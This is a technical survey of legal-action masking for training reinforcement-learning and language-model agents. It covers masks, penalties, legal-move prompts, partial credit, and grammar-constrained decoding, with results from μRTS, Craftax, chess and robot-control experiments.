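# Legal-action masking in the training of reinforcement-learning and language-model agents

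## Legal actions and the places where training can enforce them

Legal-action masking is a technique for training agents that act by choosing from a set of options. At each step a program works out which options the rules allow at that moment, sets the probability of every other option to zero, and leaves the agent to choose from the rest. The technique became common in reinforcement learning for video games, where papers usually call it "invalid action masking". People who train language models to use tools now apply versions of it to text. An action is legal if the environment accepts it in the current state: a chess move within the rules, say, or a call to a search tool with the arguments that the tool requires. (The word "mask" also names devices that have nothing to do with legality, such as the attention mask, which fixes the tokens a language model can draw on when it computes the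 next one.)

### The training loop

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a reward (a number, often zero) and arrives in a new state. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) trained an agent to play μRTS, a simplified strategy game. The agent earned one point when a worker harvested a resource and another when the worker carried it back to base. Each rollout lasted at most 200 steps.

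The policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability. In practice it is a neural network that outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each action. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. The agent then samples an action from these probabilities.

Learning means shifting those probabilities once the rewards are in. The trainer compares each reward with a baseline, and the difference is the advantage. Suppose four attempts at the same task score 1, 0, 0 and 0. With their mean of 0.25 as the baseline, the first attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and the others have −0.25. The policy gradient then gives the direction in which to change the network's parameters θ:

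∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

J is the expected reward, E is the average over many rollouts, π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at step t, and Aₜ is the advantage. For each action the agent took, the formula takes the change in the parameters that would make that action more likely and scales it by the advantage. A positive advantage raises the action's probability and a negative one lowers it.

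The formula contains only actions that the agent sampled. An agent that nearly always samples illegal actions therefore collects data mostly about illegal actions, a problem that masks address.

### A mask on four actions

Huang and Ontañón illustrate the mask with a policy that gives the same logit to four actions, the third of which is illegal. Before the softmax, the program replaces the illegal action's logit with a huge negative number, whose exponential is practically zero.

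| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 (illegal) | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Logit under the mask | 1 | 1 | −100,000,000 | 1 |
| Probability under the mask | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

Removing the probability on illegal actions and dividing the remaining probabilities by their total gives the same answer. That total, 0.75 here, is the legal mass, the share of probability that the unmasked policy puts on legal actions. The rescaled probabilities make up the masked policy. Masking preserves the ratios between the probabilities of legal actions, so if one was twice as likely as another before, it still is afterwards.

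Legal mass is worth tracking because it shows how much work the mask is doing. At 0.75 the mask multiplies each legal probability by 4/3. At 0.01 it would multiply each by 100, and the agent would play by the rules without fail on top of a network that, left alone, would break them 99 times in 100. (The mask changes the update too, since the illegal action's logit no longer receives any gradient.)

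### Why game agents had masks first

*StarCraft II* (2017), the paper that introduced the PySC2 learning environment, defined an action as a function plus its arguments, such as a move command plus a point on the screen. PySC2 had about 300 functions and 13 types of argument. Many functions make sense only in some states. For example, an agent can't move a unit until it has selected one. PySC2 therefore sent the agent a list of the available functions with every observation and counted any other choice as an error. The paper's own agents masked the unavailable functions and rescaled the probabilities of the rest, but did not mask the arguments.

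*Gym-μRTS* (2021) calls this a partial mask. A full mask also covers the arguments, and in the paper's experiments only the full mask made much difference.

Later papers quote the action count from *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which describes OpenAI Five, the system that beat the game's world champions. At each step, OpenAI Five chose one of up to 30 primary actions (such as attacking, casting a spell or using an item), one of 4 delay settings, one of 189 units as a target, and one of 81 map offsets. These choices give up to 1,837,080 combinations. In two games against the professional team OG, a hero had an average of between 8,000 and 80,000 available actions, or roughly 0.4 to 4.4 percent of the total.

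That percentage somewhat overstates the problem. A plain move order ignores the target unit, so 189 of the combinations amount to the same command, and duplication of this kind accounts for much of the gap. Among primary actions alone, an average of 8.1 out of at most 30 were available, or more than a quarter.

μRTS gives a cleaner picture of how rare legality can get. The agent must first pick a square that holds a unit it can command, and usually there are two. On a 4×4 map a random pick succeeds one time in eight. On a 24×24 map it succeeds one time in 288, and the agent still has the rest of the action to get right.

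Legal-action masking is still in use. For example, *Two-Bridge* (2026), a StarCraft II benchmark, allows "move" only while friendly units are alive and "attack" only when enemies are present.

### When the action is a string of tokens

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe the usual way to apply reinforcement-learning terms to a language model. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the next state is the same text with that token added. At every step the model can choose from its whole vocabulary, which is about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3. Hardly any of these tokens is illegal by itself, and legality becomes an issue when they form a command.

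Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, split an agent's output into free text and actions, with special markers around the actions. Their examples of actions include `call("search", "Einstein")` and `move("north")`. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the model first samples reasoning text and then the action that the environment executes.

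For a language-model agent, an "action" can mean either a whole call, which the environment accepts or rejects, or a single token, which the model samples. Masking during sampling, known as constrained decoding, therefore has to work on unfinished calls. Once the model has written `call("sea`, for example, the mask must block every next token that cannot lead to a legal call. The reasoning before the call usually has no grammar to enforce, so the mask has to switch on when the call begins and off when it ends.

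Many training implementations use a third, larger unit and treat the model's entire output as a single action, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Algorithms without a learned value network then give every token in that output the same advantage. If a rollout reaches the right answer despite a botched tool call, the update makes the botched call more likely along with the rest of the output.

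### Calls that do not parse and calls that cannot happen

A shop's support agent might have a tool called `refund`, whose action schema (the written specification of what the agent may output) requires an order number and an amount. If the agent writes `refund(order=4471, amount=` and stops, the failure is syntactic because no parser can read the call. The complete call `refund(order=4471, amount=20)` parses, but if the shop has already refunded that order in full, its system rejects the call, which is a semantic failure.

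Syntactic and semantic legality differ in the information needed to check them. A checker can detect syntactic errors, including missing arguments, wrong types and tools that do not exist, from the text and the schema alone. Checking semantic legality also requires information about the state of the world when the agent acts.

Researchers categorize agent failures differently, which makes their error rates hard to compare. *Sentry* (2026) groups malformed calls, missing arguments, unsupported tools and invalid targets into one category, "action validity failures". *UniACE* (2026) separates output that a program cannot parse from calls to nonexistent tools or with invalid parameters. *Empowering Large Language Model Agents through Action Learning* (2024) comes closer to distinguishing syntax from semantics, since it recognizes that an action in the action space can still be invalid if its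 conditions are unmet.

The clearest case is *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025), in which agents move objects between bins. The paper counts badly formatted output separately from well-formed moves that are physically impossible, such as taking an object from a bin out of reach. Scripts assigned all the labels from the environment's logs, without human judgement. A program can therefore detect both kinds of illegal action in that environment, which is necessary for masking either.

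The boundary between syntactic and semantic failures can also shift. If a program rewrites the refund schema before every step to allow only order numbers still eligible for a refund, an ineligible number becomes a syntactic failure, and a mask built from the schema will catch it. The program must then check the shop's records at each step. A game engine can easily supply that kind of information, but an outside web service may not supply it at all.

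An action can be legal and still be a bad idea, such as a refund to the wrong customer. *UniACE* has a separate category for actions that are formally valid but make no sense given the goal.

### Prompt, sampling step, environment, loss

The easiest place to enforce legality is the prompt. The developer describes the tools and their arguments, perhaps notes which actions are currently possible, and relies on the model to comply. PySC2's list of available functions works the same way in a game, since the agent can use or ignore it. A prompt may make legal calls much more likely, but it does not set the probability of any illegal call to zero.

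A mask at the sampling step guarantees legal actions, but only for the choices it covers. Yang and colleagues write that constrained decoding guarantees well-formed output by construction, whereas with an open vocabulary the model must learn to produce valid output from the reward alone. Huang and Ontañón masked the choice of which unit to command and which to attack, but their agents could still sample wrong parameters for the action they had chosen.

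If sampling doesn't block an illegal action, the environment has to handle it. It can do nothing, as in the StarCraft II experiments of *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), where an unavailable action wasted the turn. It can return an error message, which for a language model becomes part of the next state and gives it a chance to try again. It can also subtract from the reward. Huang and Ontañón compared masking with illegal-action penalties of 0, −0.01, −0.1 and −1. With any of these responses, the agent has to take an illegal action before it can learn from the mistake.

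The last place where training can apply a mask is the loss, the quantity that the optimiser minimises, after the rollout has finished. Training code multiplies each token's log-probability by one or zero, and tokens multiplied by zero do not contribute to the update. The textbook on human feedback uses such a loss mask to exclude the prompt, which the model did not write. A trainer can also mask malformed calls or whole rollouts. This cannot prevent an illegal action, which has already happened by then. It also removes useful training signal along with the noise, so an update that skips a malformed call does not directly make that call less likely next time.

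Real systems combine these approaches. OpenAI Five filtered out unavailable primary actions before sampling. The game treated an action with an invalid target as no action, and the loss left out parameters the chosen action did not use, on the grounds that their gradients "would be pure noise". A statement that a system "uses masking" is therefore not very informative unless it also specifies where the masking happens and which parts of the action it covers.

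### Training from preferences

A game has a score, but many of the things people want from a language model do not, so developers train on human judgements instead. They collect preference pairs, each with two outputs for the same input and one marked as better. A reward model is a network, usually a fine-tuned language model, that learns from these pairs to give the better output the higher number.

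In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then fit a reward model to people's preferences, and finally run reinforcement learning with the reward model's score as the reward. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, keeps the policy close to the reference model, a frozen earlier copy of the policy.

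Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It trains the language model directly on the preference pairs to widen the gap between the log-probabilities of the better and the worse output, each measured relative to the reference model.

Where training can enforce legal actions depends on the method. RLHF samples fresh outputs, so a mask can act on them. But Zhang and colleagues describe preference-based training as a single-step problem in which the episode ends as soon as the model answers. The model then has no later state in which to recover from a rejected call. Ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of pairs and samples nothing during training, so a sampling mask can affect it only earlier, when the outputs in those pairs are generated.

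## Whether to mask: effects on exploration

An agent learns only from the actions it tries, so the main argument for masking concerns exploration, when the agent tries actions whose value it does not yet know. The three most relevant ways of handling illegal actions here are a hard mask (applied at the sampling step), a penalty for illegal actions and, for a language model, a list of legal actions in the prompt.

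### Masks against penalties in μRTS

The classic comparison is the μRTS harvesting experiment that Huang and Ontañón published in 2020. Its networks were tiny by today's standards, but the design is clean because the arms differ only in how they handle illegal actions. Every arm used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far one update can move the policy. Each run lasted 500,000 steps, on maps of four sizes, with four random seeds per setting.

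The experiment had two other arms besides the penalties and the mask on units and targets. One used unmasked scoring, which samples from the masked policy but computes the update from the unmasked probabilities. The other tested agents without the mask after they had trained with it. The table gives the average return (total reward per rollout) over the last ten rollouts, and how much of the training had passed before that average reached 40, which counted as solving the task.

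| | 4×4 | 10×10 | 16×16 | 24×24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, return | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Mask, training needed to solve | 8.7% | 11.1% | 11.5% | 18.4% |
| Unmasked scoring, return | 59.6 | 40 | 40 | 38.5 |
| Unmasked scoring, training needed to solve | 11.7% | 14.0% | 30.6% | 49.1% |
| Penalty of 0, return | 30.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Penalty of −0.01, return | 40 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Penalty of −0.1, return | 30 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
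| Penalty of −1, return | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Mask removed after training, return | 33.5 | 25.9 | 17.3 | 17.4 |

On the smallest map, a penalty of −0.01 worked about as well as the mask, and the agent trained with it solved the task after 14.3 percent of training. On the larger maps, no agent trained with a penalty achieved a return above 1. The masked agents needed about twice as long on the largest map as on the smallest, although the largest has 36 times as many squares.

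Penalised agents sometimes struggle to find the first reward, as Huang and Ontañón stress, but this can't fully explain their poor results. On the 24×24 map, they found their first reward after 1.4 to 1.9 percent of training, or roughly 7,000 to 9,600 steps, compared with about 350 steps for the masked agents. The penalised agents still finished at 0.5 or below, despite having some 490,000 steps left.

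On the largest map, agents trained with a penalty of −0.01 or −0.1 had stopped choosing invalid units by the end of training, but they had not learned to harvest. Agents trained with no penalty still chose an invalid unit on 198 of 200 steps.

The size of the penalty is also hard to choose. An untrained agent on the largest map takes illegal actions at nearly every step, so over a 200-step rollout it loses about 2 points with a penalty of −0.01 and about 200 with a penalty of −1, while solving the task earns only 40. Agents trained with the harshest penalty did worst or joint worst on every map. With a weak penalty, an agent may learn to take an illegal action because it gains more than it loses.

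Unmasked scoring earned the highest return on the 4×4 map, where the agent learned to cross to the other side for more resources. It slowed down badly as the maps grew. Its policy also changed far more between updates, because those updates change the scores of illegal actions too.

Agents trained with a mask did surprisingly well when it was removed after training. On the 24×24 map, they chose an invalid unit on 150 of 200 steps but still earned a reward of 17.4, far more than any agent trained there with a penalty. The mask had therefore helped them learn something about harvesting that they could still use without it. However, all these results come from one task in one game, with only four seeds.

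### Actions that fade before the agent needs them

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism that may partly explain why an agent that had found a reward would fail to build on it. Suppose an agent is in a long corridor with a staircase at the end, and the action "descend" is illegal everywhere except on the staircase. Each time the agent tries to descend in the corridor, nothing happens, which is worse than walking on, so the update lowers the probability of that action. Because the agent uses the same network weights in every state, the update also lowers the probability of descending on the staircase, where the agent has never been. By the time it gets there, it hardly ever tries to descend.

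No explicit penalty is necessary for this. A wasted turn is enough, as long as some legal action would have been better.

The researchers prove a version of the claim for a policy whose logits are linear in a set of features. Write φ(s) for the features that the network computes from state s, and s\* for an unvisited state in which action a is legal. All n actions start out equally likely. The theorem has two conditions, which must hold until the agent first reaches s\*:

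1. In every state the agent visits, action a is illegal and its expected future reward is lower than that of the best legal action by some positive margin.
2. The features of s\* overlap with those of the visited states: φ(s\*) · E[c(s) φ(s)] > 0, where c(s) is the current probability of a in state s times the size of its (negative) advantage.

The probability of the action in s\* then obeys

π(a | s\*) ≤ exp(−K) / n

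K is the total amount by which the updates so far have lowered the action's logit in s\*. Each update adds to K the learning rate times the overlap in the second condition. In the proof, advantages average to zero under the policy, so the changes to all the logits in a state also sum to zero. The sum of the exponentials in the softmax therefore can't drop below its starting value of n, while the action's exponential has been multiplied by exp(−K).

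The experiments used Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. At the start of training, an agent standing on a staircase would try to descend about once in 43 steps. When K reaches 3, it would try at most once in about 860 steps, and when K reaches 5.5, at most once in about 10,500.

Zabounidis and colleagues call this exponential suppression. It is exponential in K, but the decline over training can be much slower, because each update's contribution to K contains the action's current probability in the visited states. As that probability falls, the contributions shrink and K grows more slowly.

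An obvious remedy is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability over many actions. With a bonus of weight β, the paper derives a floor under the action's probability:

exp(−r / (β(1 − γ)))

Here r is the largest possible reward per step and γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. Huang and Ontañón used β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. With r = 1, those settings put the floor at exp(−10,000), which is too small to guarantee anything in practice. A floor of one in 10,000 would need a β of about 11, over a thousand times larger, and the bonus for unpredictability would then far outweigh the reward. The agent would also keep trying illegal actions, since the bonus applies equally to legal and illegal ones.

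The derivation also seems to have a gap. It relies on the bonus counteracting the suppression in s\* itself, but training computes the bonus only in states that the agent visits. Before the first visit, any protection must come through the same shared weights as the suppression. A mask avoids the problem because an illegal action gets no update in the states where it is illegal.

In Craftax, descending requires a ladder and eight dead monsters on the current floor. Without a mask, the probability of descending when it was legal fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. With a mask, it stayed between about 0.5 and 1. In MiniHack, a dungeon game, the probability of opening an adjacent door fell from 0.09 to below 0.001.

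The final scores are much closer than these curves suggest. With three network designs, the masked agents finished Craftax at 30.4, 38.3 and 45.6, and the unmasked ones at 26.9, 36.7 and 43.9. In a smaller version of the game, the gaps were below one point, and one unmasked design came out slightly ahead. Training without a mask mostly slowed learning, and the agents had a billion frames to catch up, whereas Huang and Ontañón's agents had half a million steps. Legal actions were also more common in Craftax, where 5 to 8 of the 43 are legal in a typical state, compared with one square in 288 on the large μRTS map.

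The second condition is hard to check in a deep network, whose features change during training while the theorem holds them fixed. As a proxy, the researchers measured the correlation between features from states where an action was legal and states where it wasn't. It was about 0.8 or higher in masked agents but fell to about 0.3 for "descend" in unmasked ones. That is still positive, but the overlap was weakest in the agents that suffered the suppression. (The paper also trains networks to predict legality, chiefly for use when no mask is available.)

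These results don't automatically apply to language models, because a pretrained model doesn't start with equal probabilities and its actions are strings that share tokens. An update that makes a bad `refund` call less likely might well make good ones less likely too, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

### A list of legal moves in the prompt

*VAM*, short for "verbalized action masking" (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), writes the mask into the prompt and tests this on chess with two language models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The prompt contains the position, all the legal moves and a list of allowed moves. The model reasons in text and then writes one move between two tags. If a program can't read the move, or the move isn't on the allowed list, the attempt ends with a fixed penalty. Tokens aren't blocked during sampling, so the model can still write an illegal move.

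In theory, an infinite penalty would turn this into a hard mask, since the best policy would never choose an action outside the list. But the model would still have to learn that policy from its mistakes.

The training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to the same prompt, here eight, and measures each one's advantage against the group's average reward. If all eight contain the same move, they earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from them. A legal-move list doesn't prevent this, because the repeated move may be legal.

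VAM encourages exploration by removing moves the model has already tried from the list of allowed moves. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves, and the chess engine Stockfish rates a quiet rook move as the best. The model's eight answers contain only three different moves, none of them the rook move. The trainer removes those three from the list and samples eight more answers, with 27 moves left to choose from. This continues until the model picks the rook move or four rounds are complete. Each round is a separate GRPO group with its own prompt. The reward for a move is Stockfish's estimate of the expected result, counting a draw as half a win.

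On 10,000 held-out puzzles, the 7B model trained with VAM chose the right move 27.4 percent of the time and the 3B model 26.1 percent. Both beat ordinary GRPO with the same number of sampled answers, and the 3B model with VAM beat the 7B model without it. On the training puzzles, 8.9 percent of the moves sampled from the untrained 7B model were correct, and 5.7 percent of those from the untrained 3B model.

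These results are good evidence for pruning but tell us little about the effect of listing legal moves. The baseline prompt also listed every legal move, and the baseline penalised illegal ones. No arm left out the list or masked the tokens. Unlike the baseline prompt, VAM's describes the allowed moves as a shortlist of promising candidates, which may have helped. Zhang and colleagues do cite earlier chess training by Hwang and colleagues (2025), who found that an explicit list of legal moves was important for learning.

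The full-game results are harder to interpret. VAM models lost less value per move than the GRPO baselines in games against Stockfish, but they had trained on positions from such games, and the paper's settings list an engine opponent only for VAM. A 7B model trained with VAM on game positions lost an average of 76 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) per move, compared with 107 for one trained with VAM on the fixed set of puzzles. The model trained on game positions scored only 7.9 percent on the puzzles. Trying more moves in each position therefore doesn't make up for training on the wrong positions, and some of VAM's advantage in full games may come from the positions it trained on.

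The method also requires the environment to provide a complete list of legal actions in every state and, to determine when to stop pruning, a judge that already knows the best action. Both are available in chess, whereas a customer-service agent can list its tools but not every message it might send.

### Partial credit for output that almost parses

Another weakness of penalizing illegal output from language models is that all failures receive the same penalty. If every sampled call in a group fails to parse, an algorithm that learns by comparing rewards within the group gets no learning signal from that comparison.

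Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, give partial credit instead. Their models write JSON, a common text format for structured data, to fit a given schema. A validator calculates the share of tokens that are correct. If the text doesn't parse, for example because a bracket is missing, the validator splits it at the error, patches it and scores what it can.

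Suppose four attempts all fail, but with 90, 50, 50 and 10 percent of their tokens correct. All-or-nothing scoring gives four zeros and no advantages. With partial credit, the first attempt scores 0.9 against an average of 0.37 for the other three, so its advantage is 0.53 and the model learns from a failure. (The full method adds a score from a learned reward model to the validator's, and also trains the model to write comments about the structure as it goes.)

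The researchers collected about 40,000 schemas and held out 3,746 for testing. The table shows the percentage of outputs that passed all the checks.

| Model | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning with the validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 36.5 | 60.6 | 79.7 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 28.5 | 56.5 | 72.5 |

The 8B model improved most over fine-tuning, from 46.6 to 78.7 percent, on schemas with plain-language instructions such as "encode this text in base64". A token mask could enforce the base64 alphabet but would not normally check that the model had encoded the right text. However, about a fifth of the 8B model's outputs still failed some check, and a mask could have prevented at least the ones that did not parse. The paper's main comparison is with fine-tuning, so it does not show how well a mask would have worked.

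Training for format can also make the model worse at other things. When the 8B model had to answer in JSON, its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 95.9 to 90.9 percent after reinforcement learning. Its score on the harder MATH-500 rose from 85.6 to 88.0 percent after reinforcement learning but fell to 63.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning.

A model trained on a reward with separate terms for structure and content seems to learn structure first. *RL-Struct* (2025) reports an early phase in which the structural rewards dominate and the model learns the syntax, followed by a phase in which its answers improve. If this pattern holds more widely, a mask on syntax would mainly remove the need for the first phase, and the model would still need to explore in the second.

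### Reasoning narrows the choice

Language-model agents usually reason before they act, which affects how much a mask can help exploration. In *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) measured action entropy, the model's average uncertainty over the action tokens alone. A high value means the model might well have written a different action. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a simulated household, and WebShop, a simulated online store.

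Action entropy was generally lower when the model had reasoned first. The model often names the action in its reasoning before writing it as output. Sampling different lines of reasoning doesn't necessarily help exploration, because they can all end in the same action.

With GRPO on ALFWorld, removing the reasoning raised the smaller model's success rate from 72.8 to 83.6 percent and the larger model's from 77.6 to 86.8 percent. With supervised fine-tuning, which involves no exploration, removing it roughly halved the smaller model's score, from 39.7 to 19.9. The results with PPO were mixed.

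As a remedy, Zhang and Zhang first train the model to act before it reasons, adding randomness to the tokens where actions diverge, and then restore the usual order. Success on ALFWorld reached 83 and 86 percent, compared with 75 and 80 for a higher sampling temperature and 78 and 82 for an entropy bonus. The method did not beat GRPO without any reasoning, so the main benefit of the second stage is that the agent still explains itself.

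A legality mask doesn't solve this problem. It preserves the ratios between the probabilities of legal actions, so if the model has put 99 percent of the probability on one legal action after reasoning, the mask leaves at least 99 percent there. If the model has settled on an illegal action, the mask forces it to write something that its reasoning doesn't support. With VAM's pruning, the model instead reads the shortened list of actions before it starts to reason.

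### When the mask is wrong

If a mask wrongly blocks a legal action, the agent never samples that action or sees its reward, so no amount of training can correct the mistake, even if the action is the best one available. A mistaken penalty makes the action unattractive, but the agent may still try it occasionally and discover that it leads to a high reward.

A mask that is too loose is less dangerous, because the environment rejects the occasional illegal action, as it would without a mask. When it is unclear whether an action is legal, allowing it is usually better, at least where a rejected action does no harm.

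*Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) applies masking to continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints. Its masks define a region of permitted actions for each state, rather than a list. The "ray mask", for example, moves every proposed action towards the centre of that region so that it falls inside.

Masking clearly improved results in most of the tests. In one, an agent had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Although about 70 percent of all actions were safe on average, plain PPO ended with a return of −71, compared with 19 for the best mask.

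The exception was Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot. The researchers limited the total power to its six joints, as a battery might, and ended the episode whenever the robot exceeded the limit. More than 92 percent of possible actions exceeded it. Plain PPO learned nothing useful (a return of 1.2), while the ray mask reached a return of 1,942, with wide variation between runs. But without the limit, plain PPO did slightly better than the mask, and almost all of plain PPO's actions lay outside the region the limit had permitted.

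If the limit reflects a real battery, the robot has to give up that extra reward, but the mask would have hidden a slightly better way to walk if the limit had been a designer's guess about sensible movements. The masked agent's training curve would not have shown this, because every action was legal and the reward went up. In a simulator, a trainer can check for this by trying a sample of the blocked actions and counting how many the environment accepts.

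A tighter region reduces the time the agent wastes, but finding it may take more computation. Stolz and colleagues suggest that the best mask may not be the tightest.

### Masks that fade during training

A trainer may have only a rough idea of which actions are sensible. *CAMEL* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses such an idea to mask actions early in training, then stops using it. Gemini 2.0, a language model, wrote a short Python program that controls a simulated robot. The program suggests an action in each state, and the mask allows only actions within 0.3 of the suggestion, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the program suggests 0.5, the agent can choose anything from 0.2 to 0.8. A permanent mask would prevent the agent from ever choosing −0.4 in that state, even if that were the best action.

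The environment accepts the actions this mask blocks, so this is not legality masking in the strict sense, but it shows how to handle a mask that might be wrong. The mask applies at every step at first, and the probability that it applies then falls linearly to zero over the first 20 percent of training. The agent's input includes the current limits, so it can tell when they are in force.

Zhao and colleagues tested a bad mask by centring it on random suggestions. When the mask stayed fixed, the agent failed to learn. With the full method, which fades the mask and tells the agent its limits, the agent's final performance was close to that of an agent trained without a mask. The fixed version did neither, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of fading the mask from that of telling the agent about it.

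The programs Gemini wrote were poor controllers. Their returns were 408 on Hopper (a one-legged robot), 225 on Walker2d and 382 on Ant (a four-legged robot), while trained expert policies scored between about 3,200 and 5,200. Even so, the Ant program helped almost as much as a mask built around the expert, and the Hopper program helped somewhat. The Walker2d program mostly stood still or tilted over, and the agent trained with it did about as well as one without a mask.

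People had to choose among five candidate programs for each robot by watching videos, because the return could be misleading. On Hopper, standing still earns about 1,000 points, more than twice what the selected program earns by hopping.

A trainer could treat a doubtful rule for a language-model agent similarly, such as a ban on calling the same tool twice in a row, while keeping the mask on syntax throughout. None of these robot experiments tests this approach.

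### Choosing between them

A hard mask makes most sense when a program can compute legality exactly and with little compute, and when legal actions are so rare that the agent would otherwise waste most of its attempts on illegal ones. It is especially useful if the task depends on an action that is seldom legal, such as opening a door. The trainer has to either be confident in the legality rule or gradually phase the mask out.

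A penalty suits rules that a program can check only after the agent acts, such as whether an outside service will accept a booking. It also leaves room to correct a mistaken rule. It works best when the agent already acts legally fairly often, and in the μRTS results a small penalty worked better than a large one. For structured text, partial credit is a better starting point than a flat penalty because the model can still learn from it when every attempt fails.

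A list of legal actions in the prompt is easy to add and lets a language model consider the rules while it reasons. This approach suits cases where the list is short and changes from state to state, such as the orders still eligible for a refund. The model can still choose an illegal action, so the environment must check its choice. This approach also has the weakest evidence of the three, because the chess experiment gave the list to every model and so did not test its effect.

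Trainers can combine the three, using a mask for syntax, a list for whatever depends on the current state, and a small penalty for the remaining illegal calls. How much of this is worth building depends on the legal mass before training, which trainers can estimate with little compute by sampling. If errors are independent, a model that writes a legal call 99 percent of the time will get through ten calls without an illegal one in about 90 percent of rollouts, so it has little to gain from a mask. The share of rollouts with no illegal calls falls to about 35 percent when each call is legal 90 percent of the time, and to about one in a thousand at 50 percent.

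## Turning an action schema into a token mask

A game engine can list its legal actions, but for a language model, a program has to derive the mask for each token from a schema that describes whole calls.

### From schema to grammar to mask

Suppose the shop's support agent has two tools, `refund` and `replace`, and can also answer `none`. The customer has two orders, 4471 and 4480. A context-free grammar, which is a set of rules for building strings out of smaller parts, describes every legal output:

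```
call   ::= "refund(order=" order ", amount=" amount ")"
         | "replace(order=" order ")"
         | "none"
order  ::= "4471" | "4480"
amount ::= digit | digit amount
digit  ::= "0" | "1" | ... | "9"
```

The vertical bar separates alternatives. A converter can produce such a grammar from the schema. Each tool becomes one alternative, each argument becomes its name followed by a rule for its type, and each enum (a closed list of permitted values) becomes a list of alternatives.

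During generation, an incremental parser reads the text so far and returns the tokens that can come next, as in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023). The parser allows a token if at least one legal call begins with the text so far plus that token.

| Text so far | Tokens that pass, for example | Tokens that fail, for example |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `refund`, `re`, `none` | `Sure`, `cancel` |
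| `re` | `fund`, `place` | `turn` |
| `refund(order=` | `4`, `44`, `4471` | `9` |
| `refund(order=4471` | `,` | `)` |
| `refund(order=4471, amount=20` | `5`, `)` | `.` |
| `refund(order=4471, amount=20)` | the end-of-text token | everything else |

The program applies the mask as it would for a game. Suppose that at the first step the model gives `refund` a probability of 0.36, `replace` 0.09 and `none` 0.05, and splits the other half between the illegal tokens `Sure` and `cancel`. The legal tokens have a total probability of 0.5, so masking the illegal ones and renormalizing doubles the legal probabilities to 0.72, 0.18 and 0.10. The program then samples one token, adds it to the text, advances the parser and builds the next mask.

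In practice, a mask can exclude almost every token. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) describes a program-writing task in which the grammar ruled out 128,255 of Llama 3.1's 128,256 tokens at the first position. The model had assigned 27.7 percent of the probability at that position to the start of one illegal command and 8 percent to the start of another.

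This mask guarantees only that the text can still become a legal call. The `amount` rule above accepts any number of digits, so the model could keep writing digits until it hits the length limit, leaving an illegal call. Limiting the number of digits would prevent this. Parys and colleagues mention the same problem with brackets that the model opens but never closes.

### Tokens that straddle grammar symbols

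The grammar consists of symbols such as `refund`, `(` and `order`. A tokeniser splits text mostly by how often character sequences occur, so one symbol may take several tokens and one token may cover several symbols.

The parser advances only at the end of a symbol, so when a symbol takes several tokens, the parser's state does not reflect the tokens already generated for it. After `re`, the parser is in the same state as before the first token, although `none` is no longer possible. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, explain how masking tools track these tokens with a lexer, the component that groups characters into symbols. The lexer stores the unfinished symbol and the symbols it could still become, here `refund` and `replace`.

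Checking a token that covers several symbols requires both the lexer and the parser. Suppose the text so far ends in `order=447`, and the vocabulary contains the token `1,` (a digit and a comma). The digit completes the order number and the comma starts the next argument. The token is legal inside `refund`, which also takes an amount, but illegal inside `replace`, where the bracket should close after the order number. The program has to run the token through the lexer one character at a time and pass each finished symbol to the parser. Doing this from scratch for 128,000 tokens at every step would be slow.

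The same text can also have several tokenisations. The string `[[[` might be one token, two or three. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* converted its grammars with the model's own tokeniser, which yields one tokenisation of each string, and suggested adding spaces between brackets to remove the ambiguity, though it notes that this isn't a principled solution. If the mask accepts only one tokenisation, it may block the one the model was most likely to write, and the model then has to write a legal call in tokens that were rare in its training data.

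### What the mask costs in time

A masking engine works out once per grammar how the tokeniser's vocabulary corresponds to the grammar's symbols, then does the rest of its work at every token. In *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) made this preprocessing 17.71 times faster than earlier approaches, while matching the best of them in per-token speed.

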